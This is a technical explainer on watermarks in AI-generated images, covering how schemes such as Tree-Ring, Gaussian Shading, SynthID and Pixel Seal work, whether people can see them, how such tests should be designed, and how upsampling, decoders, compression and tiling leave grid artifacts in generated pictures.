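Many image generators are *latent diffusion models*. They start with random numbers, or noise, and refine them step by step, guided by the prompt, into a compact internal representation. An *image decoder* then turns this representation into pixels. The image decoder is part of the generator and is separate from the decoder that reads a watermark.

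Stable Signature, a 2023 method, adds the watermark at the last stage of image generation. *OSI* (2026) explains that the method's developers adjust the image decoder so that the pictures it produces already contain the watermark.

Tree-Ring (2023) and Gaussian Shading (2024) mark the starting noise. Tree-Ring puts concentric rings into the noise's spectrum. Gaussian Shading uses a secret key to decide which numbers in the noise are positive and which are negative. Both marks influence the image from the start of generation, rather than being added as a faint layer at the end. To read the mark, software runs the generation process approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the rings or the expected signs.

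*Gaussian Shading* describes its method as "performance-lossless", which is true for a single picture made with a randomly chosen key. The noise for that picture is statistically the same as ordinary noise, so the picture is no worse on average than an unmarked one, and there is no unmarked original for it to differ from. But if a service uses the same key for all its pictures, they all start with the same arrangement of positive and negative numbers, which makes them more alike.

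Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) measured this loss of diversity in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. They generated 100 pictures for each of 10 prompts and calculated how much the pictures for the same prompt differed. The average difference was 0.757 without a watermark and 0.650 with Gaussian Shading, and they describe the reduced variety as easy to see. Their own method, the PRC watermark, uses a cryptographic code to choose a new arrangement of signs for each picture. Its average difference was 0.759, about the same as without a watermark.

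Gunn and colleagues also trained a network to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key. On new pictures it did no better than guessing for the PRC watermark, but it learned to recognise every other scheme they tested. They warn that their practical settings do not fully meet the conditions of their mathematical proof, so anyone who needs the mark to be undetectable should not rely on this version.

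Later systems address particular weaknesses in these designs:

- **Reusing a key.** *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) uses a similar cryptographic code so that a service can keep the same key without making its pictures more alike.
- **Tree-Ring's damaged pattern.** The spectrum of an ordinary grid of numbers has mirror-image symmetry, like the paired peaks of a striped picture. Tree-Ring can break this symmetry, and some of the mark is then lost in the conversion back to noise. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) describes two successors, HSTR and HSQR, that preserve the symmetry. In a shared set of robustness tests, HSTR scored 0.993 for detection and Tree-Ring 0.699.
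- **Fragile individual values.** ShapeMark, from 2026, stores bits in the structure of groups of noise values instead of in single values, according to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026).
- **Slow reading.** OSI and *FARI* (2026) aim to recover the starting noise in one step instead of many.

These methods depend on the type of generator. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* says the remaining problems include inaccurate recovery of the noise and difficulty adapting the methods to flow-based generators, which turn noise into a picture differently. *Luminark* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied watermarks for autoregressive generators, which build a picture in sequence.

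### Why Google marks finished pictures

A watermark in the starting noise or the image decoder is tied to one model. Google has many generators and replaces them often, so with this kind of watermark it might need a different detector for each model or version. SynthID's encoder can mark a picture from any of Google's generators, and the payload can distinguish the sources. Gowal and colleagues state that the encoder works on the finished picture, although Cao and colleagues call SynthID an "in-generation" system.

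This approach also avoids running a diffusion model backwards for every check, which would take a lot of computation because Google expects to check far more pictures than it marks. Developers can also check quality one picture at a time, whereas a loss of variety across many pictures is very hard to test for. However, SynthID always changes the pixels, and marking takes extra time. Google aimed to add less than 10% to image generation time.

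Google can improve the decoder, but it cannot change the watermark in an image already in circulation. It therefore has to keep recognising marks from older encoders as it introduces new ones.

### What Google has not published

Gowal and colleagues do not give the design of the deployed networks, the value of $\varepsilon$, the public detector's threshold or the meaning of the payload bits. The 136-bit figure is for SynthID-O. Google's own products may use a different version, and it is unknown which version OpenAI uses. Souček and colleagues, who work on Meta's watermarks, describe the available details of SynthID as "scarce".

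Google also has not disclosed which spatial frequencies contain most of the mark's energy. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites the paper by Gowal and colleagues for the claim that SynthID embeds its signal in an image's "frequency domain", but that paper's main text does not describe the deployed system that way. Training could put the energy at any frequencies where the mark survives edits and is hard to see.

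Watermarks in other systems vary in how fine they are. The mark that Bulychev and colleagues designed is in the low frequencies, while *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* describes Pixel Seal's as fine and texture-like. Pixel Seal's mark also gets coarser in larger pictures, because the system calculates it at 256 by 256 pixels and then enlarges it to fit. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, this stretches the finest possible pattern from one repeat every 2 pixels to one every 8, although the later adjustment for edges and smooth areas can add some finer detail. Gowal and colleagues say that efficiency determined the resolution at which SynthID works, but they do not give the figure for Google's products. Nothing Google has published therefore lets a viewer tell whether a grain is SynthID from its fineness alone.

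## Can people see an invisible watermark?

Most people probably cannot see a well-designed watermark in an ordinary picture at normal size. A practised viewer sometimes can, especially in a plain area, at high zoom or beside an unmarked copy. For SynthID, the best evidence is a large test Google ran with outside raters. Such a test can rule out a mark that many people notice, but it could miss one that only a few people notice or that shows in only a few pictures. No one appears to have published an independent test.

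### How faint a pattern the eye can detect

Vision researchers test the eye with *gratings*, which are evenly spaced light and dark stripes on a plain background. A grating's *contrast* is how far its brightness rises above the average, as a share of that average. The *threshold* is the lowest contrast at which a viewer reliably gives the right answer, often 75% of the time when guessing would give 50%. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* uses the standard definition of *contrast sensitivity*, which is one divided by the threshold. A threshold of 1% gives a sensitivity of 100.

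In the experiment for *Reduced contrast sensitivity function is correlated with changes to cone photoreceptors*, a monitor showed each grating for a sixth of a second, and the participant pressed a key to report whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal. Testing six stripe widths took about 25 minutes.

Visibility depends on how wide the stripes appear to the viewer, so researchers measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree. Sensitivity usually peaks between 2 and 6 cycles per degree and is lower for coarser or finer stripes, according to *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*.

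A desktop monitor with 100 pixels per inch, seen from about 73 centimetres, shows about 50 pixels per degree of visual angle. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) puts the eye's limit for black-and-white detail at 94 pixels per degree. People can therefore see single pixels on such a monitor if the contrast is high enough, so a watermark must be faint to go unseen.

Suppose a watermark turns each row of pixels in a mid-grey area into this pattern:

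128, 129, 128, 127, 128, 129, 128, 127, …

The pattern repeats every 4 pixels, so at 50 pixels per degree it has a frequency of 12.5 cycles per degree. If the viewer zooms in fourfold, each repeat covers 16 screen pixels and the frequency falls to about 3.1, where the eye is much more sensitive.

Zooming does not change the contrast. One level in 128 is 0.8%, but a typical screen's light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so the contrast on the screen is about 1.7%. The table assumes a viewer whose sensitivity is 50 at the higher frequency and 200 at the lower one. These sensitivities are illustrative, not measured.

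| | Normal size | Fourfold zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency (cycles per degree) | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Contrast on the screen | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Viewer's threshold | 2% | 0.5% |
| Can this viewer see the stripes? | Just misses them | Yes, at more than three times the threshold |
| PSNR | 51 decibels | 51 decibels |

The PSNR depends only on the average squared change in pixel value, which is 0.5 in both cases:

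$$10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{0.5}\approx 51.$$

A different viewer or screen could change the result. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines 18 sets of measurements into one model of contrast sensitivity. The paper lists many influences besides frequency, including the brightness and colour of the background, the size of the pattern and the viewer's age. The 16 observers in one data set had a standard deviation of 3.7 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5 on the usual contrast scale. Someone that much more sensitive than the viewer in the table would have a threshold of 1.3% at normal size, and would see the stripes without zooming.

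### How texture hides a mark

These thresholds apply to plain backgrounds. A detailed background can hide a pattern that would be visible on its own, an effect called *masking*. As a rough guide to its strength, the smallest noticeable change in Bender and colleagues' figures was about eight times as large in random texture as in a uniform area.

Masking depends on how much contrast the background has and how closely it resembles the pattern. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, people needed more contrast to detect a target when the surrounding mask had 40% contrast than when it had 15%. *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes* reports that noise hid edges best when the noise and edges had similar spatial frequencies. A fine-grained watermark should therefore be harder to see in gravel or fur than against large, soft-edged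 clouds, even if the clouds vary just as much in brightness.

It is less certain how well laboratory results predict what people see in real pictures. The same researchers found that noise affected edges in natural scenes much as it affected coarse and medium artificial edges, but the results for the finest artificial edges did not match. In their experiments, noise hid the picture's edges, which is the reverse of watermarking, where the picture has to hide the noise. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* adds that its authors know of no systematic comparison of how well people detect targets on pictures of objects and on pictures of textures.

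Watermark designers nevertheless rely on masking. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) describes VectorMark, which puts more of its signal into complex textures. The changes, when amplified tenfold, closely followed a map of where people were least likely to notice them. In *AWPD*, Ao, Du and colleagues (2026) say that all watermarking algorithms exploit masking and tend to concentrate their energy in fine texture. That is too broad, since Bulychev and colleagues' system puts its mark in coarse content.

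### Why automatic quality scores mislead

Engineers would like a program to judge visibility, because human tests are slow and expensive. PSNR is a poor substitute for those tests because it ignores how large a pattern appears and averages the changes over the whole picture. For example, if a 64-by-64-pixel patch of clear sky is brightened by 10 levels in a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture, the PSNR is 52 decibels. That is slightly better than for the faint stripes, yet the square would be easy to see.

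Two other common scores, SSIM and LPIPS, have a related problem, because a picture with an obvious local flaw can still score well on either. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the two pictures, and LPIPS compares a trained neural network's responses to them.

Meta's tests of Pixel Seal show how large the disagreement can be. Souček and colleagues watermarked 1,000 generated pictures with each of nine methods and calculated several quality scores. One score comes from a program they trained on Meta's internal user study to predict how noticeable the difference from the original would be. It is measured in *just-noticeable differences* (JND), where 1 means that 75% of observers would notice the difference.

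Video Seal 0.0, an earlier Meta system, had the best PSNR of the nine methods, at 53.7 decibels, and the best SSIM, but its predicted visibility was 1.07 JND because its flaws were small but conspicuous. InvisMark and MBRS differed by only 0.3 decibels in PSNR, but their predicted visibility was 0.26 JND for InvisMark and 1.59 for MBRS. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between PSNR and predicted visibility was about 0.5, so PSNR is a weak guide to which of two marks people will notice.

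The JND figures are predictions by a company's program, and Souček and colleagues did not collect new human ratings for the comparison. The figures are stronger evidence against PSNR than for the invisibility of any particular mark.

*MT-Mark* (2025) argues that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS do not fully capture subtle colour shifts that people notice, and uses ColorVideoVDP, a score that models human colour vision. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* recommends ColorVideoVDP because it takes the display and viewing conditions into account. It also mentions FLIP, which estimates what a person notices when flipping between two pictures.

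These scores are closer to how people see pictures, but they can still fail to reflect large differences. In Meta's comparison, Video Seal 0.0 and its successor, Video Seal 1.0, received almost the same ColorVideoVDP score (9.85 and 9.84, where higher is better), although the older system's predicted visibility was more than twice as high.

### How Google tested SynthID with people

When Google launched SynthID in 2023, Gowal and Kohli called the watermark "imperceptible to the human eye". Gowal and colleagues later described the two kinds of human test Google uses to check this.

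In the internal test, team members saw a picture and its marked copy side by side, in random order, and had to say which one had the watermark. They could zoom in and out, and they usually knew what the marks of a particular version looked like. Many of the pictures were ones the team had found difficult to mark. The target was a score within 10 percentage points of chance (50%). As the marks became harder to see, the team added an option to abstain.

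This test is demanding, but a watermark can meet the target and still be visible in some pairs. If people see the mark in a fraction $s$ of the pairs and guess in the rest, they score $0.5+s/2$, so a score of 60% would mean they saw it in a fifth of the pairs. The number of pairs also matters. With 100 pairs, someone who guessed every time would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score in that range could come from guessing or from occasionally seeing the mark.

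In the external test, outside raters looked for artifacts in one picture at a time, which is closer to how people normally see generated pictures. Google used 250 prompts in 25 categories to make 1,000 pictures with Imagen 2, each 1,536 by 1,536 pixels. For each of eight watermarking methods, it collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones.

Google also included 10 dummy pictures with clear flaws to check that raters were paying attention. It discarded the ratings of anyone who correctly identified fewer than 70% of them.

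Gowal and colleagues measured visibility as the rate at which raters reported artifacts in marked pictures, minus the rate in unmarked ones. SynthID-O, the variant for outside partners, had the smallest difference. StegaStamp, a method from 2020, had the largest, and Gowal and colleagues note that its robustness comes with a large loss of quality. The table compares this ranking with the results of Souček and colleagues for the methods that both groups tested.

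| Method | Rank in Google's human test | PSNR in Meta's comparison (decibels) | Predicted visibility in Meta's comparison (JND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 2 | 48.7 | 0.45 |
| InvisMark | 3 | 46.6 | 0.26 |
| WAM | 4 | 41.4 | 0.95 |
| TrustMark-P | 5 to 7 | 49.0 | 0.19 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 5 to 7 | 53.7 | 1.07 |
| TrustMark-Q | 5 to 7 | 43.3 | 1.66 |
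| StegaStamp | 8 | Not tested | Not tested |

Google's raters confirmed that a watermark can do well on computed measures and still look bad to people. Gowal and colleagues name Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q as examples. In Meta's predictions, these two are also more visible than Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM. The results differ for TrustMark-P, which had the lowest predicted visibility of Meta's nine methods but came no higher than fifth with Google's raters. The two studies used different pictures and tasks, so each result could be right for its own conditions.

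Gowal and colleagues add in a footnote that when trained raters had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, every method except SynthID did poorly. If so, several marks that raters seldom noticed in a single picture became visible next to the original. The footnote does not give scores or the number of raters.

Google designed these tests, chose the pictures and ranked its own system first. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The external test covered SynthID-O, which may differ from the versions that mark pictures from Gemini or ChatGPT.

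### What 10,000 ratings can rule out

Google calls a watermark invisible if the external test finds no statistically significant difference. That result is stronger evidence of invisibility if the test could have detected a small difference.

Suppose raters report artifacts in 20% of unmarked pictures. If all the ratings were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be

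$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.2\times 0.8}{5000}}\approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. A measured difference of zero would then be compatible with a true increase of up to 1.6 points.

The ratings are not independent, because each version of a picture received about five of them, and a picture with a strange hand will draw complaints from several raters. If ratings of the same picture have a correlation of 0.3, then 5,000 ratings provide about as much information as 2,300 independent ones, and the margin grows to 2.3 points. Comparing each picture with its own marked copy could recover some of the lost precision.

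A small average difference can also hide a few people who see the mark very well. If 2% of raters noticed it in every picture, the overall artifact rate would rise by only 1.6 percentage points, because those raters would already have reported other flaws in a fifth of the pictures. The test could easily miss a rise that small. The rise would be the same if every rater could see the mark, but only in one picture in 50.

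"No significant difference" therefore does not mean that nobody can see the mark. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, and show that the whole margin of error lies below it. They would also need to report results for individual viewers and types of picture.

### Difficult pictures and determined viewers

Besides logos and slow gradients, Gowal and colleagues list black-and-white photographs, abstract paintings, pixel art and sparse drawings as difficult cases. Images with low contrast or few colours can also be difficult. Such pictures are rare in the datasets researchers use to train automatic quality scores, but people often ask image generators for them.

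Some images make a watermark hard to hide for reasons other than a lack of texture. In a black-and-white photograph, the red, green and blue values of each pixel are normally equal, so a mark that changes them by different amounts adds a faint tint where there should be no colour. Pixel art consists of blocks that should each be a single colour, and people often view it enlarged.

Souček and colleagues measured how much weakening a watermark in smooth areas helps to hide it. On real photographs, Pixel Seal's predicted visibility was 0.44 JND, but it rose to 1.34 when they trained a version without the map that weakens the mark in those areas. Training that pushed the encoder harder to remove visible flaws lowered the prediction to 0.30, but it also reduced the share of bits that the decoder read correctly after a combination of cropping, compression and a brightness change, from 94% to 86%.

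Systems that calculate the mark at low resolution and then enlarge it have a further problem with large pictures. Souček and colleagues warn that flaws too small to notice at low resolution can become easy to see, and that enlargement can spread changes from an edge into the smooth area beside it. The first effect follows from contrast sensitivity. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, Pixel Seal's finest pattern repeats every 8 pixels. At 50 pixels per degree, that is about 6 cycles per degree, near the eye's peak sensitivity. The finest pattern the full-size grid could hold would be at 25 cycles per degree.

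Viewers can improve their chances in several ways:

- **Zooming in.** This helps most with fine patterns. With too much zoom, a pattern can become too coarse for the eye's best range. At sixteenfold zoom, the stripes in the worked example fall below 1 cycle per degree.
- **Raising the contrast.** A tenfold increase would turn the stripes' range of 127 to 129 into 118 to 138. It would amplify compression noise and the generator's own artifacts just as much.
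- **Practising.** Google's developers had this advantage, but most people never see a labelled example.
- **Comparing with an unmarked copy.** Flipping between the two makes structured changes stand out, even if neither picture looks odd by itself.

Only the last of these links what the viewer sees to the watermark, so a viewer cannot tell what caused the grain in a GPT Image 2 picture by zooming in on it.

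### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing test needs the same pictures with and without the watermark, saved in the same format at the same quality. It should include a random sample of what people ask the generator to make, to estimate how often the mark is visible in practice, and a separate set of the types of picture in which the mark is hard to hide, to find out where it shows. The researchers should choose both sets before anyone looks at the marked copies.

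In each trial, a viewer would see both versions in random order and have to choose the marked one, with no option to abstain. People differ in how readily they report a flaw, so without a forced choice, a cautious viewer who sees something faint may say nothing. Viewers should first practise on labelled examples. Some should view the images from a fixed distance at a measured screen brightness, without zooming, and others should be free to zoom and raise the contrast. A separate group should judge single pictures, as ordinary users do.

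The test also needs copies with the watermark at two and four times its normal strength. If viewers cannot find even those, there is a problem with the task or the screen, and failure at normal strength proves little. If they can, the researchers can estimate how close the normal mark is to being visible by finding the strength at which people choose correctly 75% of the time. To estimate such a threshold for ordinary gratings, researchers may repeat each combination of frequency and contrast 20 times or more, according to *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*.

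The number of trials a study needs depends on what it is trying to show. One possible claim is that viewers see the mark in fewer than 5% of pairs, which corresponds to a score below 52.5%. If the mark is invisible, about 2,500 independent trials would give an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. A study that reuses the same pictures and viewers would need more.

Looking for exceptional viewers takes fewer trials. Someone who guesses has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting at least 70 of 100 pairs right, so the chance that any of 50 viewers would do so by luck is about 0.2%. If one did, and repeated the result with new pictures, that would show that at least one person can see the watermark, whatever the group's average.

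To test whether people can see SynthID's watermark, researchers need Google or a partner to supply the same images with and without it. Meta has released Pixel Seal, so outside researchers can make these pairs and run the test themselves.

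## Where do unintended fine-grained patterns come from?

Many unintended fine-grained patterns arise when a generator enlarges a picture. It usually composes the picture on a small internal grid and then expands it, which can leave neighbouring pixels slightly uneven. The generator applies the same steps across the whole picture, so the unevenness forms a regular pattern. Researchers have measured such patterns in pictures from many generators, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, but there is less evidence for the newest commercial systems. Sharpening, compression, upscaling and repeated editing can also produce or strengthen fine patterns.

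### From a small grid to a large picture

In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, most of the computation takes place on a grid one eighth as wide and high as the final picture. For a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, the grid is 128 by 128. Each position holds several numbers that together describe a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The image decoder then turns these numbers into pixels.

The decoder typically does this in stages, doubling the grid to 256, then 512, then 1,024 positions across. At each stage it applies *filters*, small tables of weights for calculating each new value from the values around it. Training sets the weights, and the decoder uses the same ones across the whole picture, so a slightly wrong weight causes the same small error at regular intervals.

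Each doubling also enlarges the errors left by earlier stages. Suppose the first doubling produces a grid 256 positions across and leaves every second position a little too dark. Each position later becomes 4 pixels wide, so the pattern repeats every 8 pixels in the finished picture. A similar pattern from the second doubling repeats every 4 pixels, and one from the last doubling repeats every 2.

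### A flat row, enlarged

A simple way to double a row of pixels is to insert zeros and then smooth the result. Take a flat row with the values 10, 10, 10. After the zeros go in, it is

10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0.

A filter then adds half of the left neighbour and half of the right neighbour to each value. An original pixel stays at 10 because both its neighbours are zero. An inserted pixel becomes 0 + 5 + 5, which is also 10. Away from the ends, the row is flat again.

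If training had settled on 0.49 instead of a half, the inserted pixels would come out at 4.9 + 4.9, and the row would be

10, 9.8, 10, 9.8, 10, 9.8.

This faint alternation repeats every 2 pixels, so its frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel. Rounding the values to whole numbers would remove it here. But in a brighter area with values of 200, the same filter would give 200, 196, 200, 196, and the pattern would remain after rounding.

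A filter that handles flat areas perfectly can still leave traces wherever the picture has detail. If a row $x$ has $N$ pixels, the spectrum of the row with zeros inserted is

$$X_{\text{up}}(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/(2N)}=X(k),\qquad k=0,\dots,2N-1.$$

The spectrum $X$ repeats after $N$ steps, so the longer row's spectrum contains the old one twice. A wave with a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel in the small row appears in the large one at 0.05, where it should, and again at 0.45. The smoothing filter has to remove this copy. With weights of a half, it multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by $1+\cos(2\pi f)$, which leaves the copy about 2.5% as strong as the real wave. For finer detail, at 0.3 cycles per pixel in the small row, the copy is still about 26% as strong.

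In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) derived this copying effect and tested how hard it is to undo. They shrank real images to half their size and trained a small network to restore them. Even when they added a penalty for errors in the spectrum, neither one nor three layers of filters 3 pixels wide could remove the distortion. Three layers of filters 5 pixels wide greatly reduced it. They also found that networks that enlarged images by inserting zeros produced too much fine detail, while networks that filled the gaps by interpolation, which averages neighbouring values, produced too little.

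### Why a grid of 8 pixels gives several peaks

A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels need not be a single smooth wave, and its spectrum usually has several peaks. Suppose a row of $N=8M$ pixels consists of the same eight values, $p(0)$ to $p(7)$, repeated $M$ times. Its spectrum splits into two factors:

$$X(k)=\left(\sum_{j=0}^{7}p(j)\,e^{-2\pi i kj/N}\right)\left(\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}e^{-2\pi i km/M}\right).$$

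The right-hand factor adds up the repeats. It equals $M$ when $k$ is a multiple of $M$. For any other $k$, the repeats cancel and the factor is zero. The multiples of $M$ correspond to 1/8, 2/8, 3/8 and 4/8 cycles per pixel, plus the average brightness at zero and the mirror images. In a row of 1,024 pixels, these peaks are at $k=128$, 256, 384 and 512.

The left-hand factor sets the height of each peak. If one pixel in every eight is slightly too bright, all the peaks are equally high. If pixels simply alternate between light and dark, the pattern also repeats every 8 pixels, but only the peak at 4/8 remains. In a two-dimensional image, the peaks form a grid of bright points at multiples of 1/8 in both directions.

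### From checkerboards to diffusion models

Early neural networks left patterns that anyone could see. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced many of them to an enlargement method in which each value in a small grid contributes to a patch of the larger picture. If the patches are 3 pixels wide but start every 2 pixels, they overlap unevenly. In a row, every second pixel receives contributions from two patches and the others from only one, so with equal weights, the flat row of 10s becomes 10, 20, 10, 20. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, which produces a checkerboard.

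A network can learn weights that compensate, but Odena and colleagues found that this is hard to do completely in practice. The checkerboards appeared even in networks with random weights, before any training, so training could not have been their only cause. They disappeared when the researchers changed the enlargement method to copying each pixel to its nearest neighbours and then applying an ordinary filter.

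Designers widely adopted this kind of remedy, but traces remained in the spectrum. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* tested the cause by training three versions of StyleGAN, an older, adversarial type of generator, with the same data and settings but different methods of enlarging the picture. The larger the smoothing filter, the fainter the grid in the average spectrum of 10,000 pictures. This is strong evidence that enlargement caused the grid in that generator.

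Diffusion models leave similar traces. For *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 pictures from each generator, removed most of the visible content with a denoising program, and averaged the spectra of what was left. Averaging helps because the content varies from picture to picture and a grid pattern does not. Two latent diffusion models that enlarged their internal grid fourfold had peaks at multiples of 1/4, and a similar model that enlarged it eightfold had peaks at multiples of 1/8. All three models had different training pictures, but the two with the same enlargement factor had the same spacing between peaks, so the factor is a more likely explanation for the spacing than the training pictures.

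Corvi and colleagues also found regular patterns in images from generators that build a picture from a sequence of coded patches, and concluded that every generator they tested produced artifacts. But the strength of the patterns varied a great deal. According to *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), a related analysis found distinct patterns in images from Stable Diffusion but weaker ones in those from OpenAI's DALL·E 2. These patterns can differ enough between generators for software to check which one made a picture, as Yao and Juarez (2026) do in *FARE*.

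### Do newer commercial generators still leave grids?

Several generators leave a measurable grid in their pictures. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 uncompressed pictures from each of eight commercial and downloadable generators. To find out how often the grid appears in a single picture, they calculated each picture's average strength at the frequencies where a pattern repeating every 8 or 16 pixels would produce peaks. They set the threshold so that about 5% of real photographs would exceed it. The table shows the share of generated pictures that exceeded it.

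| Generator | Repeat of 8 pixels | Repeat of 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% |
| SDXL | 53.6% | 33.4% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% |

Nearly all the DALL·E 3 pictures have a measurable grid, although OpenAI documents only metadata for that model.

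These measurements do not include Google's Nano Banana Pro. The closest evidence for that model comes from *Scientific Image Synthesis* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific diagrams. The researchers gave image models written descriptions of problems in physics and other subjects, and compared some of the results with human-made figures from the SeePhys collection. The spectra of Nano Banana Pro's diagrams were much like those of the human-made figures at low frequencies, but had consistently more energy at high frequencies.

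Lin and colleagues suggest that this excess arose because the real figures had lost fine detail through printing and scanning, while the synthetic ones had perfectly crisp lines. A further comparison also points away from the trace of a generator or a watermark. They found the same excess in all 11 systems they evaluated, which appear to include three that do not generate pixels with an image model. In those three, a language model writes a Python program and ordinary plotting software draws the diagram, so an image decoder cannot have caused the excess.

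Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by printing and scanning the synthetic diagrams. The study covered only diagrams, which are mostly thin lines on white, so the result may not apply to photographic scenes. It found a general excess of fine detail, not the sharp peaks at regular intervals that a grid would produce, so it does not establish that Nano Banana Pro leaves a grid. It also did not separate the model's own output from the SynthID watermark that Google adds.

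The evidence on OpenAI's generators after DALL·E 3 is also indirect. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, the model that made ChatGPT's pictures in early 2025. When asked to return a blurry picture unchanged, it returned a sharp one. It also tended to add unrequested detail, such as fine wrinkles on Einstein's face. They inferred that the system might contain a *super-resolution* step, which enlarges a picture and fills in plausible detail, but acknowledged that a preference for sharp pictures in the training data could have the same effect.

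As further support, Yan and colleagues cite a detection program called NPR, which looks for traces of enlargement. They report its accuracy on GPT-4o pictures as 99% in the text but 78.25% in the results table. If the table is right, NPR did worse than three other programs in the same test, and its result is weak evidence for enlargement in particular. Yan and colleagues also suggest that "watermark-like features" could help explain why software recognises the pictures, but they did not test for a watermark.

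The same researchers tried to work out how GPT-4o turns its internal representation into pixels. They trained a program on 10,000 pictures from each of two kinds of generator, and it consistently classified GPT-4o's pictures as coming from a diffusion model. This is suggestive, but the program could only give one of two answers, even if the true design is something else. Corvi and colleagues could predict the grid spacing for models whose enlargement factor they knew, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4o because the company has not published the model's design.

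### Patterns from the image decoder and from patches

Researchers can test how much the image decoder contributes without generating a new image. They compress a real photograph into the small internal grid, then use the decoder to turn it back into pixels. Any new pattern must come from the compression or the decoding.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) did this with an early version of Stable Diffusion. The errors covered the whole picture and correlated strongly (0.94) with the amount of fine detail in it. They resembled the changes that appear in untouched areas when the model replaces only part of a photograph, and the study concludes that the background artifact is a property of the decoder. But the correlation between the two kinds of change was only 0.60, so the round trip may not account for all of the difference between pictures. Mandelli and colleagues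 ran real photographs through the decoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and still found the peaks, although the overall traces were less visible than in fully generated pictures.

A decoder learns from real pictures, so it may also do slightly worse on generated material. *SPAE* (2026) compared the internal grids made from real photographs with those that a generator produces. For the usual kind of autoencoder, the pair of networks that compresses and restores pictures, the spectra differed only slightly, at high frequencies. For a newer kind that uses larger internal representations, the generated grids were weaker from the middle frequencies upwards. The comparison covered only the internal grids, so it identifies a possible source of error but doesn't show how that error looks in the finished picture.

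Processing an image in patches can add a coarser repeating pattern. Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes its internal grid in blocks of two by two positions, and each block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the final image. If the blocks do not quite match at their edges, the mismatch repeats every 16 pixels. This could explain why far more of this model's pictures in the table above showed a repeat of 16 pixels than of 8, but Mandelli and colleagues did not test it.

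### Sharpening and compression

Sharpening makes an existing pattern stronger. A common method increases the difference between each pixel and the average of its surroundings. In a row of pixels with values 10, 9.8, 10, 9.8, the local average is 9.9, so each pixel differs from it by 0.1. Doubling that difference gives 10.1, 9.7, 10.1, 9.7, which makes the alternation twice as strong. A service that sharpens every picture before delivery could therefore make an otherwise invisible grid visible.

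JPEG compression simplifies a picture in separate blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which can leave a grid of small steps at the block edges. Because these steps repeat every 8 pixels, they produce peaks at the same multiples of 1/8 as an eightfold enlargement. An 8-pixel grid in a JPEG is therefore poor evidence of anything but compression. For this reason, Mandelli and colleagues left out Adobe Firefly and Freepik, whose pictures came as JPEG files.

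A generated picture saved without such compression can still contain the grid, because a generator can learn it from its training pictures. Corvi and colleagues examined two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs, all JPEG-compressed at the same quality setting. The models' pictures had the JPEG pattern even though nobody had compressed them. Versions of the same models trained on a more varied collection, in which the pattern was barely visible, did not reproduce it.

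Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression completely covered the generator's own pattern in the Stable Diffusion pictures they tested. A picture downloaded from a social network may therefore have a clear grid left by compression and no remaining trace of the generator.

### Tiled backgrounds in 4K pictures

Very large pictures need a lot of memory, so upscaling software often divides them into *tiles*, processes each one separately and blends the edges. On a plain background, the software starts from almost the same input in every tile and may add almost the same faint texture. If the tiles start every 1,024 pixels, the texture will appear four times across a picture 4,096 pixels wide. Even when the texture is fine-grained, this repetition can be coarse enough to notice at a glance.

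Developers who reported faults in Google's image models in August 2026 suspected something of this kind. In *4K image generation produces repeating tiled background artifacts*, one developer described backgrounds tiled with large, soft-edged square patches that had a texture like fabric or paper. The product in the foreground, such as a shoe, often looked fine. The fault affected both Nano Banana Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and appeared when the developer supplied a reference picture with a light background and requested 4K output. Asking more explicitly for a uniform background did not reliably help.

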